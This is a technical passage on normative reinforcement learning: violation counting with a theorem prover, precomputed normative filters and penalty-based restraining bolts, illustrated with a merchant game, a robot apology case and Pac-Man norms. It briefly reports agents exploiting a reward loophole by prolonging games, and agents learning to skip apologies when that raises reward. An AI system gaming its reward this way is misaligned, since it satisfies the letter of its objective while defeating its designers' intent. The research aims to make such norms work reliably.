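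Temporal logic also worked badly for the merchant. When Neufeld and colleagues translated full compliance into a formula, it ruled out all danger, so the merchant could not leave home. The formula for weak compliance only required the merchant to be carrying goods when in danger and to have none in the next state. The best path under that formula ran through both dangerous areas, and a merchant that arrived in danger with nothing to unload could not have satisfied the formula. With the normative supervisor and the same norms, the merchant behaved as it should.

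Penalty training also failed in another way. Neufeld trained a merchant with a penalty of −1 for any move that was non-compliant under the missing-proof test. The merchant learned to avoid the second dangerous area, but in the first one it fought the bandits. Being there is a violation whatever the merchant does, so unloading and fighting both received the same penalty. The merchant's choice therefore depended on the game's rewards, which favored fighting because it let the merchant keep its goods.

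The forbidden-action test would not have separated the two either. Suppose a robot has a duty to deliver medicine and, failing that, a duty to call a nurse. If the door is locked, it can only call the nurse or do nothing. The rules about doing one thing at a time turn the duty to deliver into a prohibition of everything else, including the call, so the robot would receive the same penalty for calling as for standing still.

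One could set larger penalties for worse violations. Neufeld thinks this is reasonable in simple cases, but expects that when an agent is subject to many norms, it will become hard to predict how penalties of different sizes will affect it.

### Counting violations

Neufeld's solution leaves the penalty at −1 and adds a count. For a given state and action, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Build the theory Th(s, a).
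2. Run the theorem prover once.
3. Go through every atomic statement in the theory and its negation, and add one to the count for each p that has both marks, +∂O p and −∂C p.

When the merchant unloads under attack, the violation count is 1, for being in danger. When it fights, the count is 2, because it has also failed to negotiate. The agent first keeps the actions with the best long-run penalty estimate, then among those keeps the ones with the fewest violations in the current state, and finally picks the one with the highest reward. A merchant trained this way unloaded its goods in the first area and avoided the second. Counting violations adds almost no computation, because the same run of the prover also determines the penalty.

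The long-run estimate comes first because avoiding one violation now can lead to more later. Neufeld tested a map with four dangerous areas, on which a merchant that stays out of the second has to pass through two more later. The trained merchant chose to enter the second area, accepting one violation to avoid two.

This result depends on how much later violations count. Suppose the two later violations would occur three and five steps after the choice. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, they weigh 0.73 + 0.59 = 1.32, compared with 1 for a violation now, so one violation now is the better option. With a factor of 0.5, they weigh only about 0.16, and the merchant would avoid the violation now and commit two later.

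Neufeld describes the policy as minimising the expected number of violations. But the penalty is the same for one violation as for five, so the policy in the proof minimises the expected number of moves that involve any violation, with later moves discounted. The number of violations only breaks ties between actions that are equally good by that measure. The merchant would fight the bandits if doing so saved it a single non-compliant move later. Where chance plays a large part, an agent's learned estimates may rarely tie exactly, so the number of violations would rarely affect its choice.

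The count also gives every violation equal weight, so someone who writes one duty in two versions unintentionally doubles its importance. Neufeld suggests weighting violations as future work, but this would bring back the problem of choosing the weights.

### If not benevolent, apologise

The presumption of benevolence affects these counts most when a contrary-to-duty obligation depends on it. Suppose that a robot can push a visitor in silence or push the visitor and apologise in the same action, and that it has these rules:

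- the duty: ⇒O benevolent
- the presumption: ⇒C benevolent
- the pushing rule: push ⇒C ¬benevolent
- the apology rule: ¬benevolent ⇒O apologise

As with the duty to report in an earlier example, the apology rule needs a proof of ¬benevolent, so a push that merely blocks the presumption is a violation without a duty to apologise. Applying the counting algorithm by hand gives the following numbers of violations:

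| What the robot does | No presumption | Presumption and pushing rule equally strong | Pushing rule stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses an empty hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushes a visitor and apologises | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pushes a visitor in silence | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Only the last column ranks the three acts in the order people would want. In the middle column, a silent push and a push followed by an apology each count as one violation. A learning agent would then choose between them by reward, and if apologising takes time, it would learn not to apologise.

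The first column has the opposite fault. The silent push gets a larger penalty than the push with an apology, but the harmless walk across an empty hall also counts as a violation, so the push with an apology is penalized no more than the walk.

Here too, the simplest fix is to give each defeasible rule about bad conduct priority over the presumption. An author who cannot rank them all could have the program carry its verdict into the next move. If a check finds that "benevolent" was obligatory but unproved, the program would add a fact such as "unproved" to the next theory, and a rule could require an apology whenever that fact is present. But the robot would then also have to apologise after walking through a hall with its sensor off, when a duty to report the gap in its evidence would make more sense.

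### Looking up verdicts instead of proving them

Training requires a verdict on every move, and the theorem prover has to derive each one. A single run of the prover is fast, but a long training period may involve millions. Many of these runs are redundant because states often differ only in ways irrelevant to the norms.

Neufeld therefore calculates all the counts in advance. The algorithm runs the counting algorithm on every combination of the labels that occur in the norms, paired with every action, and stores the results in a table called a *normative filter*. During training and afterwards, the agent only has to look up its current labels and action. The same table supports filtering, penalties and counting.

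The pacifist merchant's norms use two labels, whether the merchant is in danger and whether it is under attack, so the table covers four combinations for each action. It took 484 milliseconds to build. Training for 3,000 games then took 21 milliseconds, compared with 4,542 when the prover ran at every step. Neufeld reports a reduction of about 99.5%, which leaves out the time to build the table. Including that time, the saving is 89% for 3,000 games and about a third for 500, and the table saves time overall after roughly 330 games. Each further label in the norms doubles the table's size, and any change in the norms requires rebuilding it.

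A table of numbers also contains no reasons. Neufeld proposes a reporting module that restarts the theorem prover whenever the agent picks an action with a count above zero, then records the theory and the counts for all the alternatives. A count of zero would not trigger a report. If the rules include a presumption, zero can mean either that positive evidence showed that the duty was fulfilled or that the rules contained nothing against the action. The table does not show which.

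### Restraining bolts

Researchers never applied the benevolence norms to the large neural networks that most current learning agents use, but they did apply some of Neufeld's other norms. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler trained such networks with *normative restraining bolts*. A bolt is a list of norms, each with a description of what violates it and the number of points to subtract for each violation.

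The descriptions are formulas of temporal logic for finite games. For "p is obligatory when q", the formula is true if at some point q holds and p does not. A program turns each formula into a small automaton that reads the labels of every new state. When the automaton detects a violation, the agent loses the points and the automaton resets to detect the next one. The network receives the state of each automaton along with its view of the game, so it can track duties with a deadline.

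The bolts punish violations instead of rewarding compliance because an earlier version with rewards had a loophole. An agent counted as complying with a norm even when the norm was not in force, so it could collect rewards by prolonging the game.

Neufeld and colleagues used a maze of 5 by 18 cells with two ghosts, and they averaged each result over 20 trained agents that played 10,000 games each. Without norms, agents trained with deep Q-networks, a standard method, ate 3.7 ghosts per game. Under the vegan norm they ate 0.009 and won 93% of their games. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation ate 0.005. Two other systems, which plan with an explicit model of the game, had averaged 0.06 and 0.19. The advantage was less clear when agents were free to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. Deep Q-networks then averaged 0.053 violations and proximal policy optimisation 0.024, compared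 with 0.03 and 0.05 for the two planning systems.

The agents' perception again limited how well permissions worked. The agents trained with proximal policy optimisation used their permission to eat blue ghosts much less, probably because their features made the colours hard to tell apart. Agents that learned from images committed more violations under the same norms, because scared ghosts turn very pale.

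The hardest test combined three norms. Pac-Man had to eat a ghost before his score reached 100, he was not allowed to eat ghosts, and if he ate one he had to pause for a turn. The first two conflict, and the third is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation missed the deadline in about 3% of games, ate 1.1 ghosts per game, close to the minimum of one, and almost always paused afterwards. The bolts avoid the pacifist merchant's problem because points are subtracted separately for each violated norm, so eating a ghost without pausing loses more points than eating one and pausing.

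The drawback is that the size of a penalty matters again. The points come off the game's score, so too small a penalty would leave ghosts worth eating. Neufeld and colleagues look for suitable sizes by testing 100 candidate settings for each set of norms, with five trained agents per setting. Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on a single processor core, so a full search at that length needs around 2,500 core-hours, whereas a supervised agent can adopt a new norm at its next move.

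They also gave up strict priority between norms. In their example, a car's most important norm is to avoid collisions. Under strict priority, the car would never leave a perfectly safe garage if the road were even slightly less safe, much like the Pac-Man that stood still. Their measure for choosing penalties instead accepts slightly more violations of an important norm if this prevents many violations of a lesser one.

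The 2026 system no longer uses defeasible rules, and it has no theorem prover or constitutive norms. It expresses exceptions as additional temporal formulas and resolves conflicts by the size of the penalties. It could not derive that eating a ghost counts as eating a person, or that an act was benevolent because nothing showed otherwise. Neufeld and colleagues assume that a labelling function supplies every term the norms use, and they warn that labelling errors would lead to undeserved or missing punishments.

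Anyone imposing benevolence with a restraining bolt would still have to choose a presumption, because a missing label counts as false. A bolt that punishes the absence of the label "benevolent" punishes every unlabelled step, while one that punishes the label "harmful" lets every unlabelled step pass. The choice of label therefore sets the presumption, as the rule ⇒C benevolent would, but the presumption is not an explicit rule, and evidence can defeat it only by changing the label.
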